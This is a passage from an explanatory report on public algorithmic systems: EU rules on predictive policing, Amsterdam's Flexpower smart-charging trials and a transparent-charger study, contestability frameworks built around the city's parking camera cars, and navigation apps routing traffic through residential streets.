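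The ordinance, as quoted by Techwire, lets the council approve such technology if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports it, that it protects civil rights, and that it "will not perpetuate bias". PredPol endorsed the ordinance, saying that its software already met these conditions. But the exception shifted the burden of proof. In Los Angeles, critics had to show that the system did harm, using records that the police controlled and had kept badly, whereas in Santa Cruz anyone who wants the software must show that it does no harm. It was easy for the council to be strict, since the police had not used the software for three years and, according to the ACLU's lawyer, nobody spoke against the ban. NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by American defence lawyers, records that New Orleans and Oakland restricted predictive policing over the following winter.

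### Law and practice since 2025

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or from personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. The European Commission confirmed in its February 2025 guidelines that place-based forecasts are in principle outside the ban, unless the system then scores individuals.

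PredPol's boxes would therefore have escaped the ban. LASER's lists are harder to classify. The program scored people, partly for belonging to a gang, but analysts picked the candidates from arrest reports and reviewed their criminal histories, so a police force could argue that this was not "solely" profiling. The distinction protects people from the serious wrong of being judged by type, but it does not separate systems that have a feedback loop from those that do not. Ensign and colleagues demonstrated the loop using only counts of incidents in two places.

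Britain is expanding both kinds of prediction. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* reported in January 2026 that the government was spending £4 million on a crime map of England and Wales, due by 2030, to predict theft, antisocial behaviour and knife crime. Sir Andy Marsh, who heads the College of Policing, also wanted to use prediction to identify the 1,000 men most dangerous to women and girls. In June 2026 the government launched a national centre for AI in policing with £75 million over three years, according to the Ukrainian news report *Камери, алгоритми й поліція* from 24 Канал. *Police.AI*, a commentary from the British defence and security institute RUSI, associates predictive analytics, among other tools, with the centre's field. Amnesty International UK had called for a ban in February 2025, after finding that almost three-quarters of the country's police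 forces had used predictive systems.

City bans have not ended predictive policing in the United States. In February 2026, the University of South Florida and the police in Sarasota started a pilot that forecasts crime to plan patrols. Federal agencies have moved towards forecasts about people. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed an investigation by the news site 404 Media into secretive Border Patrol units. These units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass names or vehicles of interest to local police, who pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. Because this looks like an ordinary traffic stop, the drivers have no reason to ask for the forecast that led to it.

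## Smart charging in Amsterdam: explanations without control

The street charging controller has a real counterpart in Amsterdam. In March 2017 the city began to vary the speed of some public chargers under the name Flexpower. Its partners were the energy company Nuon (now Vattenfall), the grid operator Liander and ElaadNL, a Dutch research institute for car charging. According to Amsterdam Smart City's *Flexpower Amsterdam*, they wanted to avoid peak loads on the grid and match demand with the supply of sustainable power.

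### Who gains and who waits

The shortage is usually in a neighbourhood's cables and transformers, not in the total supply of electricity. A charging car draws on average as much power as ten households, according to ElaadNL's *FlexPower Rapport* (2024). Many drivers plug in when they get home, just as their neighbours start cooking. If the grid operator reserved full power for every home and every charger at once, it would soon have no room for new connections.

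Flexpower therefore varied the limit on each charger by time of day. *Impact of smart charging for consumers in a real world pilot* describes the first trial, in 2018, in which 39 stations supplied less current from 7:00 to 8:30 and from 17:00 to 20:00, and more at other times. *Flexible Charging of Electric Vehicles* covers a larger trial, with 432 stations, between November 2019 and March 2020. These stations reduced the current from 18:00 to 21:00 and raised it at night, and during the day the limit rose and fell with the intensity of the sun. By the time of the study described below, Flexpower covered 452 of the city's roughly 2,500 stations. It followed fixed rules and did not learn from its results.

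Suppose a station offers a car 4 kilowatts between six and nine in the evening and 11 kilowatts afterwards. A driver who plugs in at six and leaves at nine gets 12 kilowatt-hours instead of the 33 that full power would have supplied. A neighbour who plugs in at the same time and stays until morning has a full battery either way. An older plug-in hybrid that can draw only 4 kilowatts charges at the same rate under both limits. Drivers who can charge on a sunny afternoon do best.

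ElaadNL's *Méér laden op een vol elektriciteitsnet door eerlijk te delen* (2023) reports that the first two phases reduced the peak load by 44 per cent and still delivered 97 per cent of the energy that cars would have taken without a limit. That average doesn't show how the loss was spread among drivers. Nobody would notice a loss of 3 per cent in every session, but if the whole loss fell on one session in ten, those drivers would each lose about 30 per cent of their charge.

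The benefit to the grid was modest. SEEV4-City's *Final report Amsterdam Flexpower Operational Pilot* puts it at 470 kilowatts less demand on an average evening and €47,000 of avoided investment. Carbon emissions per unit of electricity fell by only 0.07 per cent. Showing drivers the message "the sun is out, so you are charging faster" on a screen would therefore have explained the speed correctly, but it would have been a weaker justification for the scheme than the capacity left free on the cable.

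In Amsterdam, public authorities decided that cooking dinner takes precedence over charging a car, and that a nurse on call should wait as long as a driver who is home for the night. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Informatiedocument Vooraankondiging Overname Openbare Laadinfrastructuur* (2022), which announced a tender to take over existing public chargers, put preventing strain on the regional grid first among the city's aims. A national guide, Nationale Agenda Laadinfrastructuur's *Handreiking Netbewust Laden* (2023), shows municipalities how to write "grid-aware charging" into their contracts with charging companies. The companies' software carries out the policy, and drivers see only that their cars charge more slowly.

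### A charging station that explains itself

In 2016, as public concern about AI and internet-connected devices was rising, the grid company Alliander and ElaadNL asked a design agency, The Incredible Machine, to find ways to make smart charging transparent to drivers. The agency built the Transparent Charging Station, a speculative design made to provoke discussion rather than to go into service. Its display showed the software's decisions in the style of a video game. The station also had priority rules. A shared car, for example, could charge sooner, faster and for longer than a private one.

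The design attracted a lot of interest, but it did not show whether such a display would be useful on a street. In 2019 ElaadNL and the agency started a second project to design a screen that would suit existing Flexpower stations. The municipality and the Amsterdam Institute for Advanced Metropolitan Solutions joined them. Kars Alfrink, a design researcher at Delft University of Technology, worked with a co-author to advise the designers and lead the evaluation. At the same time, the two and their colleagues studied what the project's experts and the drivers each understood by transparency, and published the results in 2022.

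The prototype was a full-size cardboard copy of an Amsterdam charging station with a tablet on top. The screen listed the rules that governed the charging speed, such as the time of day, the available solar power and priority for shared cars. It showed the current state of each rule and its effect on the speed. At the end of a session, the driver saw a "receipt" with the energy delivered, any changes in the rules during the session, and a code for downloading a copy. The prototype did not control a real charger. The researchers prepared the screens beforehand and switched between them with a hidden remote control as the driver acted out charging a car.

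The researchers set up the prototype beside working fast chargers at a site in the centre of the Netherlands and invited people who came to charge. Five drivers took part on one day and four on another, seven men and two women. The researchers told them only that the station was "smart" and adjusted its speed according to several factors. The drivers thought aloud while using it and then gave a semi-structured interview, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but can follow up on the answers. Between the two days, the designers fixed some problems, such as by replacing amperes, which meant little to the drivers, with kilowatts.

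The researchers used reflexive thematic analysis, in which they label passages of text and gradually group the labels into themes. Alfrink labeled all the material, a co-author independently labeled part of it, and the two refined the themes together. The experts' views came from project documents, including the funding proposal, and the drivers' views came from transcripts of the sessions. A funding proposal is good evidence of what a project promised its backers, but it may not include its writers' doubts.

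### What experts hoped for and what drivers wanted

The documents describe the software as a black box that truthful information can open, so that drivers can judge whether the system treats them fairly. The practical aim was acceptance, since the experts feared that unexplained slow charging would put people off electric cars. One document called for a positive tone with "no algorithmic doom scenarios". The documents did not discuss whether software should ration electricity at all. Information chosen to win acceptance can succeed without giving drivers better reasons to accept the system.

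Most drivers were indifferent to the automation. They assumed competent engineers had thought about it, and they approved of a stable grid and greener electricity. One said she should not have a choice between her own convenience and the common interest. But drivers did mind the extra reading. Many were already struggling to swipe the card and plug in the cable in the right order, and they wanted to know how full the battery was and when it would be ready. One driver was interested in how the system worked but would rather have read about it afterwards.

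Giving priority to shared cars drew the strongest objections. None of the nine drivers drove a shared car, and some asked what would count as a shared car and who would decide. An Amsterdam resident connected the rule with the city's left-leaning politics and feared that politicians would take it further. The rule came from the design project, whereas the Flexpower trials varied charging speed by hour and sunlight. The reaction suggests that the drivers were indifferent to automation itself but cared once they could see whom a rule favoured.

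The screen also led people to expect a choice. Several drivers mistook the status indicators for buttons and thought they could choose green electricity, choose a lower price or let the shared car go first. When one of them learned that she couldn't change anything, she asked about the information, "If I have no influence on it, what should I do with it?" When asked what they would do if they disagreed with a decision, most drivers said they would look for an ordinary charger, and one said they would complain on Twitter. Nobody mentioned using the receipt as evidence for a complaint.

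Although the design gave them no control over charging, several drivers said the information might lead them to charge when the sun was shining or outside peak hours. Others admitted that they would change nothing. Alfrink later recalled in TU Delft's *Give people control over AI systems that impact their lives* that the design had informed people, but that they were "not impressed" because they could not change anything.

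### How far nine drivers and a cardboard charger can take the argument

The prototype delivered no electricity, so no driver in the study went home with a half-empty battery because of a rule on the screen. Participants could easily be indifferent to delays they did not experience. The researchers acknowledge that their sample was unusually well educated. All the participants also drove electric cars, so the study offers no evidence about residents who have lost a parking space to a charger.

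The site matters too. People at a fast charger are on their way somewhere and wait beside the car, so a screen full of text is especially unwelcome. On a residential street, a driver plugs in, goes indoors and may not think about the charging speed until morning. That driver would probably pay even less attention to the screen, but might welcome a message on the phone. The setting could also distort the answers in the other direction, because someone who depends on the only charger on the street cannot easily go elsewhere.

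Nine interviews are too few to estimate what proportion of Amsterdam's drivers are indifferent. They are better evidence that explanations can create an expectation of control, because the researchers watched people look for the controls. The researchers did not test whether real control would have made the explanations worth reading, which would have required a second version of the prototype with a working choice, such as a button for drivers in a hurry.

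### Transparency as a subject for debate

Alfrink and his co-authors concluded that transparency should be a process of communication between experts and citizens, in which the system gives both sides something to argue about, rather than a feature that engineers add to a charger. They draw on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (taking one's business elsewhere) and voice (speaking up to change something). The drivers thought almost entirely of exit, as customers would, but the charging rules are public policy and the drivers are also citizens with a say in it. The researchers therefore wanted channels for voice at or near the charger.

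Gemeente Amsterdam's *Marktconsultatieverslag openbare laadinfrastructuur op het LS-net* (2022) lists suggestions for judging bids to run the city's chargers. They include transparent communication with drivers, customer-friendliness and how well the equipment fits into the streetscape. A bidder could score well on all of these without letting anyone question the peak hours.

However, other people can use the information, even though drivers found the screen tiresome. A journalist could compare charging speeds across neighbourhoods, a councillor could ask why the slow hours begin at six, and an auditor could check whether the company kept to its contract. The study tested one kind of information on one audience, so it cannot show that transparency is pointless without individual control.

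That reply does not justify the screen, though, because the receipt covered a single session and a councillor needs records for whole neighbourhoods. The reply is compatible with the conclusion about debate if the operator publishes those records and the council has the power to act on them.

### Meaningful transparency in civic AI

In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (October 2025) develop the argument for public services in general. They use "civic AI" for the AI that cities build into their services and infrastructure. They call transparency meaningful when it relates to people's lived experience, supports action and is technically possible to produce. These criteria depend on who is asking and in what circumstances, so the same disclosure can be meaningful to one group and useless to another.

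They consider lived experience the new part. Designers should start from how residents encounter a system and how they already understand it, and should provide different information for different people and questions without overloading them. The cardboard charger failed to do this because it explained rules when drivers wanted to know when they could leave.

Transparency is actionable when it can lead to change. A law or regulator may be able to compel the organisation to act, or publicity may damage its reputation. People may be able to leave, correct their data or help redesign the service. They can also act by working out together that the system treats their group worse, which an individual receipt cannot reveal. For street charging, a published comparison of neighbourhoods could reveal such a difference, but it would help only if someone had the authority to change the charging limits.

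Meeting the technical requirement takes more than an explainable algorithm. Privacy law or a supplier's commercial secrets may block disclosure, and a city may lack the staff to analyse thousands of cases. Because Flexpower uses fixed rules, it is easy to explain the charging speed. Comparing neighbourhoods fairly is harder, since charging records reveal when people are at home.

Murray-Rust and colleagues give freedom-of-information requests as an example of how the answer can vary. Many individuals find the procedure and the resulting documents opaque, but a committed citizens' group can obtain and interpret the documents and connect them to a problem its members recognise. The reply about journalists and auditors therefore fits into the theory, since intermediaries can make technical information meaningful to others.

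The paper does not test its conceptual framework on a working system. The framework favours real-time information, on the grounds that people find it harder to engage with a decision long after the event. This suits a driver whose car has stopped charging, but it is less useful for detecting unequal treatment, which relies on past records.

### Charging in Amsterdam now

By March 2026 the city had 5,000 public stations with 10,000 charging points, as well as 240 fast chargers, according to *Amsterdam reaches milestone of 10,000 public charging points and 240 fast chargers* (2026). Some points automatically reduce their power in response to the load on the grid. In March 2025 the city and three companies also began a six-month trial of a voluntary scheme at more than 3,000 points. The European Alternative Fuels Observatory explains that drivers with a charging card from ANWB, the Dutch motoring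 association, could enter their departure time in its app. Equans, the company that runs the chargers, then spread the charging over the time available, and drivers received cashback based on electricity prices.

This gave drivers the control that the prototype lacked, but only over an additional delay that they agreed to in return for money. The Observatory's account mentions no way to override the underlying automatic limit. Information for drivers can also make that limit sound better than it is. ElaadNL's *Informatie FlexPower Amsterdam* (2022) presents the results under the heading "smart charging = faster charging". It gives the peak hours and mentions that charging is somewhat slower then, but the heading does not match the experience of a driver who can charge only in those hours.

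A winter trial in the province of Utrecht went further than Amsterdam in letting drivers opt out. Operators slowed about 3,500 public chargers between 16:00 and 21:00, but drivers could choose full power if they needed it immediately. In late February the chargers drew 5.79 megawatts at around seven in the evening, compared with an estimated 11.46 without the limit, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Netbewust laden vermindert piekdruk op stroomnet tot 49,5 procent*. Most cars were still full in time. But sometimes the power fell so low that charging paused, and some of those cars never resumed charging. A driver whose car has stopped charging needs to know whether a rule or a fault is the cause, much as Bellotti and Edwards's homeowner needs to read the thermostat.

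On 12 November 2026 Utrecht, Gelderland and the Flevopolder switched to dynamic smart charging, in which the grid operator indicates where and when chargers should slow down. *Openbare laadpunten gaan meebewegen met drukte op lokaal stroomnet*, from the Dutch grid operators' association Netbeheer Nederland, says that drivers can opt out "in most cases". Some will get a warning in their charging app, sometimes a day ahead, but both the warning and the opt-out depend on the company. Liander is also testing a voluntary approach at 12,000 charging points in Gelderland until the end of January 2027. Drivers who agree to wait get back about 10 per cent of the cost of a session on average, according to IO+'s *EV drivers receive compensation for reducing strain power grid* (2026), although only about 60 per cent of Dutch electric cars can connect to the app.

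Netbeheer Nederland's *Thuislaadpunten helpen deze winter in heel Nederland de drukte op het stroomnet* explains that this winter's national scheme moves home charging out of the evening peak only for drivers who sign up. Drivers who have no driveway and rely on public chargers may instead have to find out that a limit exists and then opt out.

An opt-out also works only if few people use it, because the peak would return if a whole street opted out on the same evening. It gives one driver full power for one session but does not change the peak hours or the choice of streets. Neighbours without an electric car, who share the cable and may have given up parking spaces to the chargers, have no charging session to opt out of. They would have to ask the municipality to change the arrangement.

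## Camera cars in Amsterdam: a design framework for contestable AI

Each parking fine in Amsterdam concerns one car at one moment, and the car's owner has a right to object. Smart charging gave drivers no such dated decision to appeal. The city checks more than 190,000 parking spaces with camera cars. A person drives each car while its cameras read the number plates of parked vehicles. Alfrink and colleagues, who also studied the cardboard charger, used these cars to ask what people would need to challenge the rest of the system too, including its purpose and the policy behind it.

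### From scan to fine

Suppose a courier stops in a paid parking space at 10:14 and carries parcels into a building. A camera car passes, and its software reads the van's number plate, blurs bystanders and other plates, and sends the number to the National Parking Register, a database of permits and payments. If the van has a right to park, Amsterdam anonymises the data after 48 hours, according to *Tax enforcement*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in July 2026.

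This van has no permit and the courier has not paid. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes what happens next. The driver has five minutes from the scan to pay, although someone who is unloading has no reason to. An inspector at the company that runs the system for the city then looks at four photographs to check that the software read the plate correctly and to see whether anything excuses the driver, such as unloading or waiting at a traffic light. If unsure, the inspector sends a colleague on a scooter to check.

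The camera car photographs the van in passing, while its doors are shut and the courier is indoors. The inspector sees a parked van and confirms the violation. The municipal tax authority looks up the owner and sends a fine, which Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) set at €78.50 for 2025. The owner has six weeks to object through a website that shows the photographs, and can add evidence the cameras missed, such as a timestamped delivery record.

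Alfrink (2024) recounts in *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* that the city added the human review and the website only after it had begun using the cars and realised that some drivers had a good excuse. Alfrink also points out that errors more often affect people who have to stop at the kerb, such as parcel couriers and parents dropping off children.

Agora Verkehrswende's *Zuverlässigkeit von Scan-Fahrzeugen in Amsterdam (2025)* (2026), from a German transport think tank, gives the city's figures. The cars make about 62 million checks a year, which lead to roughly 740,000 fines (1.2 per cent of checks). Owners contest 17.7 per cent of the fines, and the city upholds 63.9 per cent of the objections. It therefore cancels about 84,000 fines, or one in nine, although the system is right in 99.9 per cent of all checks.

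The Dutch data protection authority considers that second figure misleading. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), it estimates that more than 10 per cent of camera-car fines in the Netherlands are wrongful, and it urges municipalities to measure errors as a share of fines instead of checks. Amsterdam's figures complicate this estimate, because the city attributes 81.1 per cent of successful objections to mistakes by drivers, which it forgave. Errors in scanning or interpretation account for 8.4 per cent, and errors in the register or data transfer for 7.6 per cent. Without the forgiven mistakes, the city cancels only about 2 per cent of its fines. However, the city classified the objections itself, and neither percentage includes wrongful fines that nobody contested.

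Delay adds to the harm. A driver who finds a paper ticket under the windscreen wiper learns of a problem the same day, but a letter takes days, and the cars may pass several times before it arrives. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a resident who received nine wrongful fines and a wheel clamp because a municipality had failed to record a new number plate properly. In such cases, the resident has to object to every fine.

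### What an appeal cannot reach

A successful objection cancels the fine but leaves the cars' routes unchanged. Some municipalities use records of past fines to send more cars to streets where fewer drivers pay. This resembles the feedback loop in predictive policing, because more checks produce more fines. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects the difference between streets to shrink as more drivers start to pay, and suppliers say their software guarantees every district a minimum number of checks. The authority still warns of indirect discrimination. To show it, a driver would need the routes and the number of checks per street, which are not included in the fine.

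An appeal also cannot limit what else the cars record, and pedestrians caught on camera have nothing to appeal because they receive no fine. Amsterdam uses the cars to measure demand for parking, to record which types of permit holder park where, and to detect vehicles on the pavement. By 2023 it was also using them to find stolen cars and was exploring their use for advertising taxes and rubbish collection. Each extra task costs little because the cars are already on the road. According to TU Delft's *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology*, police in Rotterdam used scan cars during the pandemic to check whether people were keeping 1.5 metres apart, and were reprimanded in December 2022 for violating privacy law.

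Finally, the city's elected government sets the parking policy, including what parking costs, who can have a permit and how high the fine is. Courts can review whether the system is lawful, and the Amsterdam court of appeal has ruled that the camera cars did not breach the human right to private life. But courts will not replace a lawful policy with a better one.

### Where the framework comes from

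The framework draws on four earlier ideas about contestability, which Alfrink and colleagues summarise. Hirsch and co-authors, writing about mental health software in 2017, defined it as people challenging a machine's predictions. Because any model will sometimes be wrong, someone should be able to intervene before its output takes effect, as the parking inspector does. Vaccaro and co-authors called contestability a "deep system property" of people and machines deciding together. They also connected it with procedural justice, the fairness of the process itself, because people tend to consider a process fairer if they have a voice in it. On this view, a complaints form is inadequate if it isn't connected to the system's records. Amsterdam's objection website is better because it shows the owner the photographs behind the fine.

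Almada argued that people should also be able to intervene while developers are still building a system, and called this "contestability by design". For the camera car, this would mean asking couriers about closed van doors before the first fine. Sarra objected that human intervention is not enough if the person affected cannot argue with whoever intervenes. An inspector who rejects the courier's objection without answering it has intervened, but has not exchanged arguments with the courier.

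### Five features and six practices

*Contestable AI by Design*, which Alfrink, Keller, Kortuem and Doorn published in 2022, combines these and other works into five features of a system and six practices for developing it. The features are:

- **Built-in safeguards** limit what the software and its operators can do. The parking system could, for example, refuse to issue a second fine for the same car until the first letter has had time to arrive.
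- **Interactive controls** let people correct or override an output. The inspector already has one. Drivers could have another if the city let them correct a mistyped plate number before it issued a fine.
- **Explanations** tell people how the system reached a decision and, if they are to support a challenge, what justifies it, such as the rule on unloading. When Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens surveyed municipalities in January 2025, none of the nine whose notices it compared mentioned the camera car on the fine.
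- **Intervention requests** let people demand that a human reconsider a decision. The objection website accepts such requests, although it offers little room for discussion.
- **Tools for scrutiny** let affected people and outsiders inspect the system as a whole. Amsterdam's register entry is one example. Figures on fines and cancellations for each street would be more useful to a journalist or to the service that files objections for drivers free of charge.

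The practices cover the period from the first plan to daily operation. The camera-car examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Practice | What it involves | Example for camera cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante safeguards | The city identifies possible harms and sets limits before development starts | It forbids using the cars to monitor crowds |
| Agonistic development | People with opposing interests take part in the design and the choice of data, and the team makes use of their disagreements | Couriers, shopkeepers and residents debate what counts as unloading |
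| Quality assurance during development | The team tests the system against the interests of the people it will affect | It photographs vans with closed doors and checks whether inspectors recognise a delivery |
| Quality assurance after deployment | The operator tracks performance and uses the results to improve the system | It counts cancelled fines by street and cause |
| Risk mitigation | The city educates users or changes the surroundings so that failures become less likely | It puts up clearer signs where many drivers make the same mistake |
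| Third-party oversight | Outsiders get the access and tools they need to audit the system | A university examines a sample of photographs in a secure environment |

The case of disabled drivers shows why several of these are needed at once. Their parking permit is a paper card placed behind the windscreen. It belongs to a person rather than a number plate, and an inspector looking at photographs may miss it. The driver can appeal each fine, but only testing, or a change in how the city registers the cards, would prevent the next one.

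The framework's main weakness is its evidence. It synthesises a mostly theoretical literature. In 2023, Alfrink and colleagues themselves noted that nobody had validated the framework and that designers lacked examples of how to apply it.

### Five loops

Public AI systems also have an institutional setting that the framework largely left out. Citizens elect a council, the council and the city's executive make policy, developers turn the policy into software, and the software helps to produce decisions about citizens. From interviews with Amsterdam civil servants, Alfrink and colleagues derived five loops that would make this chain contestable:

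1. Citizens appeal against individual decisions.
2. Citizens take part in developing the system.
3. Citizens take part in making the policy.
4. Someone monitors all the appeals together and reports patterns to the developers.
5. Someone monitors the same appeals and reports patterns to the policymakers.

Suppose a shopping street has a loading zone that becomes ordinary paid parking at 11:00, although deliveries continue until 13:00. In one month, the camera cars generate 60 fines there. Owners contest 30 and win 27 because the couriers were unloading. Amsterdam cancels one in nine fines on average, which would be about seven of these 60. If the city only handles individual appeals, 27 owners get their money back, but couriers are fined for unloading again the next month.

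If the city groups appeals by location, it can see that an unusual number come from this street. The developers learn that photographs seldom show an unloading courier, so they change the software to send an inspector on a scooter whenever a van stands there without a ticket. Wrongful fines become rarer, but each visit costs money, and the software still correctly applies a rule that does not suit the street. The appeals therefore also go to the policymakers, who extend the loading hours to 13:00. The developers enter the new hours, and a van at noon no longer counts as a possible violation.

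That change takes parking spaces away from residents for two hours a day. They have received no fines, so they don't appear in the appeals and need a say in the policy itself. The appeals may also misrepresent the couriers, because a large delivery company can employ someone to file objections, while a self-employed driver may pay without objecting. To find out, the city would also have to examine a sample of the 30 uncontested fines, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends for camera cars in general.

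### What civil servants thought

To study how such a system might work in practice, Alfrink and colleagues made a concept video of just under two minutes about a camera car that detects rubbish, which Amsterdam was piloting at the time. Three things go wrong in the video. People feel watched and avoid public spaces, the software mistakes someone's belongings for rubbish, and an outdated model sends collectors to the wrong places. Citizens then get an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and agree on a response. The city improves the system by labelling the car, deleting personal data, having a person check the images and updating the model.

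Between May and September 2022, the researchers showed the video to 17 civil servants who worked with AI in Amsterdam, and interviewed each one online, usually for 30 to 45 minutes. They grouped the answers into 13 challenges about participation, democratic control and the city's own capacity.

The civil servants broadly liked the idea but doubted that everyone would benefit. One said the video assumed "a very assertive citizen" and an official with the time and commitment to act. Residents of affluent neighbourhoods already report more rubbish and get better service as a result. The rubbish-detecting car was partly meant to correct this imbalance, so letting complaints influence it could bring the imbalance back. Some replied that a change prompted by one complaint is still justified if it helps most people. Consultation also tends to attract the same confident residents, who speak only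 for themselves and are not accountable to anyone for what they recommend.

Citizens' participation also has to fit with elected government. The elected politicians who commission a system often don't understand it well enough to debate it, and the developers who do understand it don't answer to voters. Citizens usually participate within a project, after the executive has decided to use AI. Many respondents thought the council should debate that decision. They also said that when a new city government changes a policy, nobody routinely checks whether the existing software still follows the old one. In the loading-zone example, the council could extend the hours and the cars could keep applying the earlier ones.

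The third group of obstacles concerns money and organisation. Contestability requires staff who understand the system and have time to talk, and one respondent said the officials handling freedom-of-information requests were two years behind. The city's fault-reporting software accepted reports from its inspectors but not directly from citizens. Contracts with suppliers typically ran for three years, and the city sometimes had to wait for a new tender to impose new requirements. This last problem is common, since six of the nine municipalities in a table by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had outsourced enforcement, debt collection, objections and IT.

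These interviews are good evidence of obstacles inside a city administration, because the respondents dealt with those obstacles at work, but weak evidence that the five loops would function. Ten of the 17 respondents worked in innovation and research, mostly on pilots, and all 17 were reacting to a video they had just seen for the first time. The researchers interviewed no residents or drivers.

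### An arena for conflict

The word "agonistic" in the framework comes from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe. Contrary to many theories of democracy, Mouffe argues that even reasonable people cannot resolve some conflicts through discussion, and that an apparent consensus often hides the losing side. A democracy should therefore keep places where opponents can fight over power while accepting each other as legitimate adversaries. On this view, couriers and residents may never agree about the loading zone, and any division of it should remain open to challenge.

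In *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a metaphor for designers, the "Agonistic Arena". They tested it in five workshops at Dutch design agencies with 18 practitioners. The designers heard a short introduction and received an infographic showing the features and loops. They then had an average of 40 minutes to redesign a different Amsterdam system, which estimated the risk that a reported home was an illegal holiday rental. They produced ten designs.

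The researchers identified nine main mechanisms in the designs and judged that four fitted the arena. For instance, one let a reported owner respond to the neighbour's report, and another adjusted the penalty to the circumstances. Three mechanisms were based on the view of the system as a "Black Box" that needs only to be opened. They gave people facts about how it worked but little means of disputing its rules. The other two were based on the view of AI as a "Sovereign" that directs citizens for their own good. In one, the city would calculate a risk score for every resident each year and tell them their score so that they could change their behaviour.

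Seven designs included some way to request human intervention in a decision. Only two included monitoring of appeals, and two included participation in policymaking, in each case only partially. The designers had the whole model in front of them but still concentrated on individual appeals, which the short time may partly explain. The study had no comparison group working without the arena metaphor, so it cannot show that the metaphor improved the designs. The researchers, who describe themselves as advocates of contestability, also decided which mechanisms fitted it.

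Some research has the same focus. Freiesleben and colleagues, for example, deliberately set aside everything that people might contest except single decisions.

### Do designed channels tame conflict?

An operator that designs the complaints channel can also decide which complaints it will hear. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan et al., 2025) brings together several criticisms of this kind. Most participation in AI happens after developers have made the main decisions, and it usually informs or consults people without giving them control. Critics call the worst cases "participation washing", in which an organisation takes ideas and credibility from a community without giving it any power.

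The concept video is open to this criticism. Each complaint in it leads to a better camera car, and the rubbish trucks are driving again at the end. No citizen persuades the city to take the camera car off the road. The 2022 framework's stated aim is likewise "leveraging conflict for continuous system improvement", which suits a resident who wants fewer errors but not one who objects to cameras in the street.

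Its defenders reply that contestability should not be used to win the public's trust. Alfrink states in *Propositions to accompany the PhD thesis Contestable Artificial Intelligence* that governments cannot be trusted with AI, that distrust of it is productive, and that democracy is the most responsible way to govern it. The 2023 paper similarly concludes that citizens need more than influence over models and data, because the way the executive uses technology to carry out policy must also change. The arena is meant to make systems reversible, and the theory behind it includes people's right to refuse assessment by a computer. Murray-Rust and colleagues also use the arena to guide the design of civic AI.

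This reply is convincing about the intention, but in practice it relies on the loops that reach policymakers, because an appeal or a design workshop cannot abolish a system. Designers and cities have developed those loops least. Outside pressure from campaigners, journalists and courts therefore remains necessary, especially because institutions can make small concessions to delay larger ones, as *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) documents.

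*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a more practical way to tell whether an appeals process has any effect. The operator should have to answer substantial points and keep a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rules that changed as a result. Otherwise, the paper argues, people learn that the process is "a performance". For the loading zone, the register would show whether the hours changed after the 27 successful objections.

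### What cities have built

As of late 2026, no city is known to have built all five loops. Amsterdam has the loop for appealing individual fines, and it breaks down successful objections by cause, which is the kind of information developers and policymakers would need. But its register entry lists a misread plate as the main risk and the objection website as the remedy, and describes no procedure for changing the software or policy in response to repeated objections.

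Other Dutch municipalities have parts of the monitoring loops. They meet their parking contractors monthly, quarterly or yearly, and some have used the contractors' reports, evaluations or audits to add checks before a fine becomes final or to change parking policy. These reports mainly concern the contractor's performance. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reproduces an example of a contractor's reporting requirements. Its roughly twenty items include the car's average speed, the number of scans per hour and the number of fines, but not the number of objections, so a contractor could meet every requirement without telling the city that one street produces a quarter of the complaints.

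Public registers have not filled the gap, since fewer than half of the municipalities in the authority's study had registered their camera cars. Registration alone would probably also achieve little. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a study that found "visibility without contestability" in Canada's federal AI register. The paper adds that most research has examined one system or one instrument at a time, and it proposes studying together all the instruments that govern a system and asking who can use each one.

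In the Netherlands, pressure on the policy came from outside the appeal procedure. The data protection authority combined figures from several municipalities, and the press reported half a million wrongful fines a year. On 9 April 2026, a member of parliament then asked the government whether it would hold municipalities to account, whether wrongly fined citizens should receive compensation, and whether other municipal algorithms were making similar mistakes, in questions published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026). By 28 May, officials had prepared answers for the interior minister to sign (Ministerie van BZK, *beantwoording Kamervragen over inzet scanauto's door gemeenten*, 2026).

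## Navigation apps: residents against through traffic

A driver can object to a camera-car fine, but residents have no decision about them to object to when a navigation app starts recommending their street as a short cut. The app only recommends a route to drivers, who are free to ignore it, and one extra car does little harm. But when thousands of drivers follow the same recommendation on the same evening, residents can't get out of their driveways.

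Some of those residents may never have used the app. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) point out in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* that Waze, Google's navigation app, has no explicit way to get feedback from non-users whom its routes affect.

### How a short cut can slow everyone

A routing app models roads as segments joined at junctions, estimates the current driving time on each segment, and recommends the path with the lowest total. When a highway slows down, the quickest path may run through a nearby town. As cars fill that path, it slows down too, and the app starts recommending another street. This can continue until the town's streets are about as slow as the highway.

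Drivers as a group may gain nothing from rerouting. Suppose 1,000 cars are queuing for a bridge that admits 100 a minute, so the last car waits ten minutes. An app now directs 300 of them through a town and back to the highway just before the bridge. The bridge still admits 100 cars a minute, so the last car waits just as long, but the 300 drivers have overtaken the others and part of the queue now stands in the town. If the extra merging cuts the flow to 90 cars a minute, the last car waits more than eleven minutes and the average driver is worse off.

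### Leonia closes its streets

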